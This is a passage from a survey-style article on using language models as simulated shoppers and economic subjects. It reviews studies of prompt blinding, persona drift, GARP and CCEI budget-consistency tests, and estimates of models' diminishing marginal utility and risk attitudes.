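The replication by Kong and colleagues helps to separate these explanations. They added a short description of the study, but still addressed the model as a participant, and they gave the price range as a percentage of the regular price without stating that price in dollars. Five models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 in its reasoning mode and DeepSeek-R1) all failed to reproduce the human result without the description and succeeded with it. With the description, GPT-4o's purchase rate fell from nearly 100% at the lowest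 prices to about 40% at the highest, and in its written reasoning it treated a zero price as a free product. The description therefore seems to account for much of the improvement by itself. The replication is better evidence about the slope of the curve than about its level, because Kong and colleagues compared GPT-4o with an approximate human curve read off Gui and Toubia's graph.

Unblinding has a drawback, because mentioning a pricing experiment makes it more likely that a downward slope reflects what the model learned from economics textbooks rather than how consumers would choose. Gui and Toubia's error measure is more reassuring than the slope because it compares the model's purchase rates with human ones for each product at each price.

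They also asked whether unblinding still matters after fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. They divided the 40 products into four groups, trained GPT-4o-mini on the human survey answers for three groups, tested it on the fourth, and repeated this until they had tested every group. They then repeated the whole procedure with 10,000 records of Amazon purchases added to the training data. The table gives the mean absolute errors.

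| Training data and prompts | Blinded test prompt | Unblinded test prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey, blinded | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Survey, unblinded | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey and Amazon, blinded | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey and Amazon, unblinded | 0.145 | 0.120 |

Fine-tuning on human data with blinded prompts cut the error by three quarters, from 0.532 to 0.134, whereas unblinding the prompts without fine-tuning cut it by only a quarter. Unblinding at both stages removed about a sixth of the error that remained after blinded fine-tuning, bringing it to 0.113.

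Blinding made a much larger difference once the training data included Amazon records. Those records contain purchases but no decisions not to buy, so a model cannot learn from them when people refuse. With blinded prompts throughout, adding the records raised the error from 0.134 to 0.233. Gui and Toubia argue that a blinded prompt gives the model too little information to distinguish experimental answers from ordinary shopping records. Unblinding only the test prompt lowered the error to 0.126, so a researcher who has to use a model trained on mixed data can still reverse most of the increase.

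### People fill in the blanks too

In reply to Gui and Toubia, Horton and colleagues argue that the randomisation in such experiments is sound, so researchers can always estimate the effect of changing the prompt. However, that effect may not carry over to settings where the facts the prompt leaves unstated are different. They class this as a question of external validity, which also arises in experiments with people.

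Horton and colleagues had 43 language models make a simulated hiring decision between two applicants for a dishwashing job, one of whom had a year's experience. A minimum wage of $15 an hour raised the pay of the person hired by $1.31 when the prompt left out the typical wage, and by $1.98 when it gave the typical wage as $12. They accept that Gui and Toubia's critique would explain the difference, since a model that isn't told the typical wage may guess it from what the applicants ask for. They think a human manager would probably do the same.

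Survey experiments in political science have a similar problem. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, studied surveys that ask people to imagine a foreign country and vary one fact about it. Respondents who read that the country was a democracy also changed their beliefs about where it was, which is reasonable, since the two facts go together in the real world. Asking respondents to consider the scenario in the abstract did not help. Specifying background details corrected beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but not others. Writing the random assignment into the story, so that chance decided whether the country became a democracy, worked better but raised problems of its own. Gui and Toubia found something similar with language models, where adding details helped only in part and explaining where the variation came from helped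 more.

People face the same problem as language models, but this doesn't excuse the grocery simulation's result. Gui and Toubia's human respondents also saw one price for each product and had to guess details such as expiry dates and rival brands, and their demand curve still sloped down despite these guesses.

A simulated subject consists of a short description and whatever the model infers from the rest of the prompt, so changing the price may also change the characteristics the model infers. Human respondents may revise their beliefs about the shop when they see a different price, but they remain the same people.

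Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, tested for this kind of drift outside consumer choice. They gave models a person's age and sex, followed by one of two statements about immigration, and asked about the person's race, citizenship, political party and views on other issues. Taken together, the answers depended on which statement the model had read. The measure is imperfect because real people might adjust some of their political views after reading such a statement, but their race would not change. The researchers saw the same kind of drift when simulated readers and filmgoers talked to a recommendation program that either praised or criticized a book or film.

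One remedy is to ask each simulated subject for more facts about itself and write the same answers into the persona under both treatments. In the immigration survey, adding region, income, education and marital status at first made the drift worse in several models. Questions closer to the topic, such as whether the person worked in an industry that employed many immigrants, tended to reduce it. This fits the grocery results, where a score for spending habits helped far more than general traits. The remedy did not work for every model, and none of these experiments varied a price.

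### Would a better model avoid the problem?

Gui and Toubia argue that no model can overcome an ambiguous prompt. In their proof, two questions have different correct answers, but the researcher sends the same prompt for both. The model receives only the prompt, so it gives the same answer to both questions, and at least one of those answers must be wrong.

The proof is valid, but it shows only that one prompt can't serve both questions, and a researcher running a pricing experiment has only one question. A model that always assumed an experimenter had set the price could answer that question correctly, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know how prices and purchases are related in ordinary trade. Whether models favour one reading or the other is an empirical matter, and a future model might favour the one experimenters want.

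The models tested so far have needed a description of the experiment to produce demand curves of the right shape. This includes the August 2025 version of GPT-5, the newest model in the replication by Kong and colleagues.

Lin and colleagues suggest that more capable models may drift more because they are better at inferring a coherent person from scattered hints. Their evidence is mixed. In the film test, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 4B, the two smallest and oldest models, hardly drifted. In the immigration survey, however, Gemma 3 4B drifted the most. Gemini 3 Flash's score is hard to compare with the rest because Lin and colleagues could afford to simulate only ten people with it, against 100 with each of the other models, and their measure of drift tends to be too high in small samples.

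## Do they divide a budget consistently?

In the standard laboratory test, large language models divide a budget more consistently than people do. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 2023, although its choices became erratic when researchers wrote the same prices differently. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 have since scored almost perfectly. But nearly all of these tests involve only two goods, and a perfect score does not require human-like preferences, since a shopper who spends half of every budget on each good also gets one.

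In the grocery simulation, the agent saw one price and had to guess the rest. In a budget experiment, it sees two prices and a sum to spend, then a new pair of prices, and so on, usually for 25 rounds. Because it can see that prices vary, it has less reason to read a low price as a warning about the product. A budget experiment also treats all the answers as one subject's choices and tests whether a single set of preferences could have produced them, whereas a demand curve treats each answer as coming from a separate shopper.

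### How the test works

Suppose an agent has 100 points to spend on two goods, A and B. In one round, A costs 1 point and B costs 2, and the agent buys 20 units of A and 40 of B. In another round, A costs 2 and B costs 1, and the agent buys 40 of A and 20 of B. Each basket costs exactly 100 points.

This is the same contradiction as in the earlier example of apples and loaves, but with prices in points. Each basket would have cost only 80 points at the other round's prices, so no fixed preferences can explain both choices.

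Economists call a chosen basket "directly revealed preferred" to every basket that the agent could have afforded in the same round. If the agent chose X when it could afford Y, and chose Y when it could afford Z, then X is revealed preferred to Z, even if X and Z were never affordable in the same round. GARP, the axiom introduced earlier, rules out contradictions in these chains. If X is revealed preferred to Y, then X must have cost at least the full budget in the round when the agent chose Y. Comparing baskets in pairs finds every contradiction when there are two goods, but with three or more, an agent can pass every such comparison and still prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

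GARP matters because Afriat showed in 1967 that a finite set of budget choices satisfies it exactly when some utility function explains all of them. A utility function gives every basket a number, and it explains a choice if no affordable basket has a higher number than the chosen one. Researchers don't have to assume a formula for the function beforehand.

Afriat's theorem also turns the question into arithmetic. For each round t, look for a number u(t), the utility of the chosen basket, and a positive number λ(t), the extra utility that one more point of budget would bring. The choices satisfy GARP if and only if such numbers exist and, for every two rounds s and t,

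u(s) − u(t) ≤ λ(t) × (cost of basket s at round t's prices − budget in round t)

In the example, the basket from round 2 costs 80 at round 1's prices, so u(2) − u(1) can be at most −20 × λ(1). That makes u(2) smaller than u(1). The basket from round 1 also costs 80 at round 2's prices, which makes u(1) smaller than u(2), so no numbers satisfy both conditions.

The theorem does not identify the agent's preferences, because many different utility functions can fit the same choices (Andrews 2026, *Revealed Rationality*). If the choices fit a function under which a slightly better basket is always close by, they also fit a concave one, in which an extra unit never adds more utility than the last. Choices from ordinary budgets therefore can't be evidence against declining marginal utility, and passing GARP is no evidence for it.

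GARP gives only a pass or a fail, and *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) points out that people who make many choices almost always fail. Researchers therefore report how close the choices come to passing, usually with the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). They pick a number e between 0 and 1 and count a basket as a rejected alternative only if it cost no more than e times the budget. The CCEI is the largest e below which no contradictions remain. In the example, setting e to 0.9 changes nothing, because each rejected basket cost 80 points and the limit is 90. Once e is below 0.8, neither basket counts and the contradiction disappears, so the CCEI is 0.8. Economists read this as a waste of up to 20% of the budget.

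The worst contradiction determines this score, so one careless round out of 25 can lower it. The CCEI can also equal 1 when GARP fails, if a rejected basket cost exactly the whole budget, though Andrews proves that suitable randomly drawn prices rule this out in practice. Comparing studies is a bigger problem. The score is highly sensitive to task design, according to research cited in *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026), so a model and a person who both score 0.95 in different experiments may not be equally consistent.

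### GPT-3.5 Turbo against 347 people

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, were the first to test whether a language model divides a budget consistently. They told GPT-3.5 Turbo to act as a human decision maker and divide 100 points between two goods in each of 25 rounds, with randomly generated prices. The task had four versions, each with a different pair of goods: two accounts with uncertain payoffs; a reward today and a reward in a month; money for the decision maker and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. They ran each version 100 times at temperature zero, which gave 10,000 decisions.

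For comparison, the researchers recruited 347 people from a representative American sample, after registering the design with the AEA RCT Registry. They randomly assigned each person to the main experiment or one of two variants.

They computed two scores for each subject, the CCEI and a rank correlation between the price of A relative to B and the quantity of A relative to B. The correlation is −1 if the relative quantity falls every time the relative price rises, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

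| Goods | CCEI, GPT-3.5 Turbo | CCEI, people | Price correlation, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Price correlation, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky accounts | 0.998 | 0.980 | −0.984 | −0.826 |
| Money now or in a month | 0.997 | 0.985 | −0.966 | −0.788 |
| Money for self or a stranger | 0.997 | 0.967 | −0.951 | −0.681 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.999 | 0.963 | −0.992 | −0.673 |

Between 81 and 95 of every 100 runs contained no contradiction. Measured by CCEI, people wasted at most about 4% of their budget and the model well under 1%, a small gap in money terms. The gap in price correlation is much larger. When choosing between meat and tomatoes, people often ignored a price change or responded to it loosely, while the model responded almost mechanically.

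Chen and colleagues take both results as signs of good decision-making, which is reasonable if the agent is to shop for somebody. The results are less encouraging for a researcher who wants a stand-in for human shoppers, because people respond to price more loosely than the model does. Raising the temperature to 0.5 or 1 did not make the model more like them. The consistency scores barely changed, although the model failed to give a usable answer in 4.7% of cases at 0.5 and 9.8% at 1.

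### The same budgets in different words

In the main experiment, the prompt gave prices as the amount of a good that one point buys, such as half a unit for 1 point. In one variant, Chen and colleagues quoted prices as shops do, by the unit, so the same price read as 2 points for 1 unit. In the other, they kept the original price format but listed 11 possible baskets along the budget line and asked the model to choose one. GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse in both variants than in the main experiment.

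| Goods | CCEI, prices reversed | CCEI, list of 11 | Price correlation, prices reversed | Price correlation, list of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky accounts | 0.901 | 0.843 | −0.053 | −0.589 |
| Money now or in a month | 0.884 | 0.908 | −0.116 | −0.497 |
| Money for self or a stranger | 0.698 | 0.871 | +0.267 | −0.519 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.894 | 0.780 | −0.499 | −0.533 |

The model had produced some of the tidiest demand data in the literature on the same budgets, but with prices reversed it barely responded to price for the risky accounts and for money over time. When it divided money with a stranger, it tended to buy relatively more of whatever had become more expensive, and 88 of 100 runs scored below 0.9.

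People also became less consistent and less responsive to price in both variants, with statistically clear drops for the risky accounts and for money over time. But their drops were smaller than the model's, and the model's advantage over them depended on the easier format.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the model fell back on phrases that are common in text. Text about dividing things often uses "50-50" and "equal split", so an unfamiliar price format may push the model towards the midpoint, and a list of options may push it towards "all or nothing". This could explain why it stopped responding to prices, but it can't fully explain the low CCEI, because an agent that always divides its points equally satisfies GARP. So does one that always buys equal quantities of the two goods, or one that always spends everything on A. To violate GARP, the agent has to switch between such habits in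 certain ways, for example by buying only A when A is expensive and B is cheap, and only B when the prices are reversed.

### What a high score proves

A high score rules out random choice if there are enough rounds, but two are too few. In the worked example, an agent that picks a random point on each budget line contradicts itself only if it spends less than a third of its points on the cheaper good in both rounds. That has a one in nine chance of happening, so a random agent would pass 89% of the time. With 25 rounds, there are 300 pairs of baskets that could conflict. Chen and colleagues simulated subjects who chose at random in their experiment, and 99.9% of them violated GARP. GPT-3.5 Turbo's high score therefore clearly reflects systematic choices.

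An agent could divide its budget consistently by following a very simple rule, such as spending 50 points on each good in every round, whatever the goods are. When A costs 1 and B costs 2, it buys 50 of A and 25 of B. When the prices swap, it buys 25 of A and 50 of B. Each basket would have cost 125 points at the other round's prices, which is more than the 100-point budget, so the agent never passed up a basket it could afford in one round and then bought it in the other. Its choices are therefore consistent.

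The half-and-half agent is consistent at any prices. The quantity of each good is the spending on it divided by its price, so the product of the two quantities is the product of the two spending amounts divided by the product of the prices. Prices are fixed within a round, and two amounts that add up to 100 have the largest product when both are 50, so the agent always buys the basket with the largest product of quantities. That product is a utility function that explains every choice, so by Afriat's theorem the choices satisfy GARP and the CCEI is exactly 1. The ratio of the quantities is the inverse of the price ratio, so the price correlation is exactly −1.

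This agent would have done better than both GPT-3.5 Turbo and the average person on both scores in all four versions of the experiment, without any information about what meat is or that one of the payments goes to a stranger.

GPT-3.5 Turbo did not follow the half-and-half rule exactly. The utility functions that Chen and colleagues fitted to its choices imply that it moved spending towards the cheaper good. But it gave the two goods almost equal weight regardless of what they were. On a scale where 0.5 means equal weight, the fitted weight on meat was 0.501 for the model and 0.583 for people, and the weight on the decision maker's own payment was 0.512 for the model and 0.735 for people. A researcher who used the model to study charitable giving would wrongly conclude that people care about a stranger's income nearly as much as their own, and the CCEI of 0.997 would not reveal the mistake.

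The model also behaved almost identically when Chen and colleagues told it to act as a woman or a man, a young child or an elderly person, someone with an elementary school or a college education, or an Asian or African American decision maker. None of these labels changed its consistency, its response to price or its fitted preferences. Among the human subjects, consistency and preferences did differ between demographic groups. Chen and colleagues find the model's uniformity reassuring because it suggests that the model would give every group of users advice of the same quality. They speculate that developers' efforts to prevent stereotyped answers may have produced it. In a simulated population, however, the uniformity is a defect, because the simulation should reproduce the differences between groups. A later section covers whether personas work better for other kinds of choices.

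### Newer models, same two goods

The fullest repetition is by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*. They ran the risky-account and stranger versions on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with 25 rounds and 100 runs for each. In the main experiment, they asked about one round at a time and kept the earlier rounds in the conversation. In two separate variations, they put all 25 rounds in a single prompt or replaced the free choice with a list of 21 baskets. The table gives the average CCEI for the risky accounts before the slash and for the division with a stranger after it.

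| Model | One round at a time | All rounds in one prompt | List of 21 baskets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 / 0.994 | 0.999 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 / 0.999 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 / 0.968 | 0.841 / 0.756 | 0.853 / 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980 / 0.994 | 0.739 / 0.889 | 0.902 / 0.916 |

The list of options that had lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores did not affect those of GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3, but it did lower the scores of both small models. In earlier studies summarised by Wang and colleagues, average human scores ranged from 0.881 to 0.980 for risk and from 0.860 to 0.967 for division with another person. The two large models score above both ranges, and the small ones score within them or just above. A small model that scores like a person may still make different mistakes.

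Wang and colleagues also ran what they call a Turing test, in which they drew one score from a model and one from a human subject and asked which was more likely to have come from the human distribution. All four models passed, while randomly choosing agents failed. The test is a low bar because it compares only the CCEI, and many people presumably score at or near 1. The half-and-half agent would get the same perfect scores as the best models.

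The 14 personas tested, which included occupations and demographic labels, had no detectable effect on consistency here either. The same personas changed the models' decisions in about 36% of the comparisons Wang and colleagues ran on games about sharing, cooperation and risk. A persona can therefore change an agent's choices without making them less consistent. By contrast, Choi and colleagues found that human groups do differ in consistency.

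Wang and colleagues do not report testing the reversed price quotation, which had weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's response to price the most. It is still unknown whether larger models have overcome that weakness. The question matters in practice because real shops quote prices per unit.

A smaller test gives a less flattering picture of newer models, but it is not strong evidence. In *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, Wen (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-mini the role of an economist or a biotechnology expert. The average CCEIs were 0.298 and 0.127, against 0.85 to 0.92 for agents without a specialty. A CCEI of 0.127 means, roughly, that the agent chose two baskets, each of which would have cost about 13 of its 100 points at the prices where it chose the other. That requires enormous price changes and an agent that buys almost nothing but the more expensive good. Wen also lists GPT's score in the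 study by Chen and colleagues as 0.873, but Chen and colleagues report 0.997 or more in every version of their main experiment. Wang and colleagues gave agents occupational personas and found no such drop.

The other test comes from *PyGAAMAS*, a software project for evaluating simulated agents. GPT-4.5, Llama 3.3 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored a perfect 1.0 in all 30 repetitions, while Llama 3 scored between 0.2 and 0.74. But the project's documentation describes a calculation that treats the return on each point as if it were a price, so the scores may favor agents that ignore returns. An agent that puts 50 points into each of two assets in every round would score 1, even if it never looked at the returns. An agent that put all its points into the asset with the higher return would look as if it always bought the more expensive good. If one asset pays 1 per point and the other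 2, and the returns then swap, that agent would score 0.5.

### Consistent order, shifting strength

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, on a related task. Each model chose one asset from a short menu that listed each asset's expected return and risk. The task involves no budget to divide, so it doesn't produce a CCEI, but it also tests whether a model's choices follow one stable ranking.

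When a model answers with a single letter, it first gives every possible answer an internal score, then turns the scores into probabilities with the same formula as the logit model described earlier. For models whose internals are public, Buchanan and Foster could read the scores directly, which researchers can't do with people. For the others, they estimated the scores from repeated answers, as they would have with human subjects.

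The models ranked assets with almost perfect consistency. If they preferred X to Y and Y to Z, they preferred X to Z, and they rejected assets that were worse on both return and risk. The strength of their preferences was much less stable. An asset's score changed when it moved to another position on the menu, and also when a third asset was added that was plainly worse than another on the menu. Under the logit model, adding this asset should not change the relative odds of choosing the original two.

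A shift of this kind rarely reverses a choice unless the model is nearly indifferent, so a test that looks only at the order of preference can miss it. The shift still changes the demand curve, because the share of simulated shoppers who buy at each price depends on the strength of the preference. An agent could pass a GARP test and still give a different willingness to pay when the researcher reorders the list, much as the models booking hotel rooms did.

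### More than two goods

There appear to be no published GARP tests of language models on a realistic basket, with bread, milk, detergent and dozens of other goods competing for one budget. Chen and colleagues named a supermarket test as an obvious next step in 2023. In August 2026, Andrews still described their evidence as limited to two goods and a fairly small number of budgets. Budget-line tests of models released in 2026 also seem to be missing, though the two-good test has little left to measure because GPT-4o already scores 1.000.

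Adding goods makes the test easier to pass. In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) give an example with two budget lines and two goods, where 82% of all possible pairs of choices satisfy GARP. With a third good, about 95% do. They prove that, for a fixed number of rounds, the share that passes approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, provided that relative prices keep varying.

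Two choices contradict each other only if the agent could have afforded each round's basket at the other round's prices. This requires the agent to concentrate its spending in each round on goods that were relatively cheap in the other. With two goods, an agent can easily do this by accident. With a hundred, a random shopper spreads its money thinly, and the cheap and expensive goods roughly cancel out, so a contradiction is less likely. Crawford and Tian find that this effect is large in simulations based on supermarket scanner data.

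A high CCEI on a full shopping basket would therefore be weaker evidence of consistency than the same score on meat and tomatoes, unless the experiment had many more rounds. The 99.9% failure rate of random agents applies only to the two-good experiment, so each new design needs its own test with random agents. Andrews notes that more rounds are cheap to collect from a model, and suggests using the shortfall from a CCEI of 1 as a training penalty so that models learn to choose consistently. Andrews also cautions that a perfectly consistent agent can have terrible objectives.

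The best human benchmark for a slightly larger problem is an experiment with three goods and 50 rounds, which Aguiar and Kashaev reanalysed. Only 20 of 154 people satisfied GARP, and the average CCEI was 0.870, so a simulated population would have to be noticeably inconsistent to match them. Aguiar and Kashaev also took Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts series of numbers instead of text, and fine-tuned it on artificial consumers who always satisfied GARP. This cut its error in predicting the real subjects' baskets by 31% for the next round and by 17 to 18% over the next 5 to 15 rounds. The consistent examples helped because most subjects came close to satisfying GARP even though they violated it.

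The closest thing to a test of language models with many goods concerns morality instead of shopping. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) put five moral questions to 39 models over many rounds and varied the combinations of answers on offer, much as changing prices vary the baskets a shopper can afford. It compared each model's consistency with that of random answers to the same rounds. Seven of the 39 models, including versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Sonnet, were more consistent than 95% of the random sets, and two of those were more consistent than 99%. This may be partly because random answers look more consistent when there are more things to trade off, as Crawford and Tian explain. But the results also leave open whether the near-perfect scores on two goods would hold with more goods.

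## Do they value each extra unit less than the last?

There is little evidence, and most of it concerns money. The only direct test with goods appears to be one from 2023. In it, a simulated shopper with more yoghurt at home offered less for another pot, though the drop was smaller than the researchers expected. A simulated diner who had drunk a few glasses of wine offered no less for the next one. Models' choices between gambles suggest that they value each extra dollar less than the one before, but how much less depends on the model.

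### Three ideas under one name

Economists use "diminishing marginal utility" for three different things, and a simulated shopper can show one without the others.

The oldest idea is that each further unit of a single good adds less utility than the last. *Statistical Microeconomics* (2012) gives the textbook condition, in which utility rises with quantity but its second derivative is negative. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) reaches the same idea without putting numbers on satisfaction. In its example, Robinson Crusoe has three units of water and uses them to drink, cook and wash, in that order of importance. If he loses one, he stops washing, so the third unit is worth only as much to him as washing is. Researchers can't observe satisfaction, but they can ask how much someone would pay for one more unit, and that amount should fall as the person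 gets more.

If a person values a second $50 less than the first, they should prefer a sure $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) uses this choice to define risk aversion, and most estimates of how models value money come from similar choices.

A shopper with plenty of bread and few apples will give up a lot of bread for one apple, but less for each further apple. Modern demand theory needs only this falling rate of exchange, because it uses utility only to rank baskets of goods.

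The half-and-half agent from the budget experiments has a downward-sloping demand curve for apples, although the utility of an extra apple never falls. Its utility is the number of apples times the number of loaves. With four loaves in the basket, one apple gives a utility of 4, two give 8 and three give 12, so every apple adds the same amount. Squaring the utilities gives 16, 64 and 144. The ranking of baskets stays the same, so the agent makes the same purchases, but each apple now adds more than the last (16, then 48, then 80). With either formula, the agent spends half of its points on apples, so it buys fewer as their price rises.

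The agent would give up fewer loaves for each extra apple as it gets more apples. It is indifferent between 2 apples with 8 loaves, 4 apples with 4 loaves, and 8 apples with 2 loaves, so it would give up two loaves per apple for the first two extra apples and only half a loaf per apple for the next four.

The 2023 toothpaste curves provide even less evidence about how shoppers value extra units, because each simulated shopper bought one tube or none. If three shoppers would pay up to $5, $4 and $3 for a tube, one buys at $5, two at $4 and all three at $3. The curve slopes down because the shoppers differ, and it would look the same whether they valued a second tube as much as the first or not at all.

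### Yoghurt and wine

Israeli, Brand and Ngwe tested directly in 2023 whether language models value each extra unit less than the last, but short descriptions of their result conflict. They reported "minimal evidence" of diminishing marginal utility in slides from September 2023 and repeated that conclusion in slides from May 2024. The Marketing Science Institute's one-sentence summary of their working paper, however, lists "declining marginal utility" among the realistic results.

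*Can AI Predict Whether Shoppers Would Pick Crest or Colgate?* (2023), a Harvard Business School article reposted on the blog Eponymous Pickle, describes research with a GPT-3 model. The researchers told the model that a customer had bought yoghurt before and how much was still at home, then looked at what the customer would pay for one more unit. The price fell as the stock grew, but by less than they expected. They also asked the model to act as a random restaurant-goer who had already drunk a few glasses of wine. On average, it offered the same price for further glasses.

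"Minimal evidence" is therefore the better description. The institute's summary fits only the direction of the yoghurt result. The test also had no human answers for comparison, only the theory and the researchers' own expectations. Brand and colleagues do not mention marginal utility in their April 2026 abstract.

Ngwe's explanation for the wine result is that the model may also take the number of earlier glasses as a sign that the customer really likes wine. The grocery simulation had the same problem with prices.

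An invented example shows how this could hide a real decline. Half of a restaurant's customers are occasional drinkers who would pay $6 for a first glass of wine. The other half are wine lovers who would pay $12 for a first glass, $10 for a second and $9 for a third. At $8 a glass, only the wine lovers drink. Before anyone has drunk, customers would pay $9 on average for a glass. Customers who have had two glasses are all wine lovers, and they would also pay $9 for the next, although every wine lover values each glass less than the last. A model asked about someone who has had two glasses could therefore give a flat price if it answers for the sort of person who has usually had that many.

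The same inference could have weakened the yoghurt result, since people with a fridge full of yoghurt tend to like it. Yoghurt also keeps for a while, so someone with four pots may want a fifth for next week. Even a careful human subject might therefore be willing to pay only a little less for it.

### What another dollar adds

Chen and colleagues, whose budget experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo appears in the previous section, also estimated how quickly extra money loses value. They assumed that an amount of money z gives utility

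u(z) = z^ρ / ρ

so that the next dollar adds z^(ρ − 1). If ρ is 1, every dollar adds the same amount. If ρ is below 1, each dollar adds less than the one before. With ρ at 0.5, for example, $100 gives a utility of 20 and it takes $400 to reach 40, so the next $300 adds only as much as the first $100. Some other studies write the exponent as 1 − r, where r measures risk aversion.

For risk, Chen and colleagues added up the weighted utilities of the two possible payoffs, and for time, the utilities of the payment today and the payment in a month. For sharing and food, they used a related formula in which ρ sets how quickly the rate of exchange between one's own money and a stranger's, or between meat and tomatoes, falls. The table gives their estimates and, calculated from them, how far the rate of exchange falls when the quantity of one good doubles relative to the other.

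| Choice | ρ, people | ρ, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Fall per doubling, people | Fall per doubling, GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky accounts | 0.335 | 0.488 | 37% | 30% |
| Money now or in a month | 0.981 | 0.466 | 1% | 31% |
| Money for self or a stranger | 0.330 | 0.520 | 37% | 28% |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.386 | 0.491 | 35% | 30% |

In the risk task, extra money loses value for both people and the model, but faster for people. Based on curvature alone, an even chance of $100 or nothing would be worth about $13 to people and $24 to the model. But people also gave the better payoff a weight of 0.618 instead of 0.5, as if it were more likely than the worse one, while the model's weight was 0.508. With these weights included, the gamble is worth about $24 to people and $25 to the model. Two subjects with different utility curves can therefore value the same gamble almost equally, so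 the curvature parameter ρ doesn't fully measure risk attitude.

The time estimates differ far more. The estimate for people was 0.981, which means they treated a dollar today and a dollar next month as nearly interchangeable and put most of their points wherever they bought more money. If a point buys 10% more money after a month's wait, the estimates imply that people would take about ten times as much money later as today, while GPT-3.5 Turbo would take only 16% more. Chen and colleagues describe the model's preferences as slightly different from people's, which understates the gap in this task. A simulated population based on this model would spread its money over time at almost any rate of return.

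More worryingly, the model's four values of ρ all lie between 0.466 and 0.520, while the human values run from 0.330 to 0.981. People's choices depended on what they were dividing, but the model seems to have divided points the same way for risk, time, charity and groceries, so calling that its "value of money" is probably misleading.

These estimates also depend on a few decisions in the analysis. Chen and colleagues restricted ρ to 1 or less because any higher value would produce the same all-or-nothing choices as 1. The fit therefore could never show extra dollars gaining value. They left out subjects with a CCEI below 0.95, and they fitted no curves to the two task variants with reversed prices or a list of options because the model's choices there were too inconsistent. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) is more flexible, fitting many formulas to a model's choices, including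 some whose curves bend one way for small amounts and the other way for large ones.

Even a well-estimated curve may be a poor guide to how rich and poor households differ, because it counts only the money in the experiment. If ρ = 0.335 applied to everything a person owned, someone with $50,000 would value a dollar only about 0.1% less after winning $100, and would value an even chance of $100 at within a few cents of $50. People in such experiments are more cautious than that, so their caution must come mostly from how they feel about small gambles. Finding the same caution in a model therefore doesn't show that the model will treat an extra $100 as mattering more to a poor persona than to a rich one.

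### Risk attitudes in later models

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, offered nine models a series of gambles to find each gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the model treated as equally good. As the sure amount rises, a consistent subject should switch from the gamble to the sure amount only once. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo did this reliably enough to be analysed. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the estimates in the table, did not.

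The researchers fitted a curve whose exponent plays the same role as ρ. Over gains, both models were less risk averse than the people in the classic experiments, though the researchers call the models' risk aversion "similar" to people's in the paper's introduction, so the gap may be modest. Both models treated the probabilities of gains as stated, whereas people treat small chances as larger than they are. This agrees with the weight of almost exactly one half that Chen and colleagues found for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In these two studies, the models came closer than people did to valuing a gamble at its average payoff.

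When Ross and colleagues told GPT-4 to be risk averse, its choices over gains shifted only slightly, and asking it to reason step by step made no substantial difference. Showing it one example of a cautious choice did make it more cautious. Showing it two examples, one of a gain and one of a loss, led it to mix up the two behaviours and weakened the effect.

The broadest recent evidence comes from Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment, described in the previous section. One sample choice is between a return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10% and a return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. All twelve models were risk averse, but the degree differed between developers. Buchanan and Foster therefore conclude that the same menu leads to materially different portfolios depending on whose model makes the choice. They measure risk aversion as a penalty on variability, which can't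 be converted into a value of ρ. The models also had to answer without reasoning first. And a model could avoid the riskier asset because financial writing treats a high standard deviation as bad, regardless of how the model values extra money.

Buchanan and Foster then fine-tuned an open model towards chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely. A researcher could use this method to give simulated subjects the risk attitudes of real ones. A model's default risk attitude may therefore reflect its developer's training decisions as much as the attitudes of the people who wrote its training text.

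Other work also finds that risk attitude depends on the model. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) ranked six models from bold to cautious in three tasks. The ranking was almost the same each time, except for Grok 4. In a review of earlier research, Reusens and colleagues also report that some models are more risk averse than others. Switching models in a simulation would therefore change the apparent preferences of the whole population, even if every persona stayed the same.

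### Knowing the rule

*STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can solve microeconomics problems, not what they would buy themselves. It divides microeconomics into 58 elements, including marginal utility and diminishing marginal utility, and tests 27 models on 21,000 multiple-choice questions, each with one correct answer. In one question, Sophie is buying textbooks, and the model has to calculate her consumer surplus (the difference between what she would pay and what she does pay) from her demand function and the price.

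The commercial models did fairly well on the properties of demand functions but much worse when they had to solve for the best choice themselves. One element required them to find the cheapest way to reach a given level of satisfaction, but they often solved the more familiar problem of getting the most satisfaction from a given budget. This mistake accounted for 51.2% of GPT-4o's wrong answers and 48.9% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

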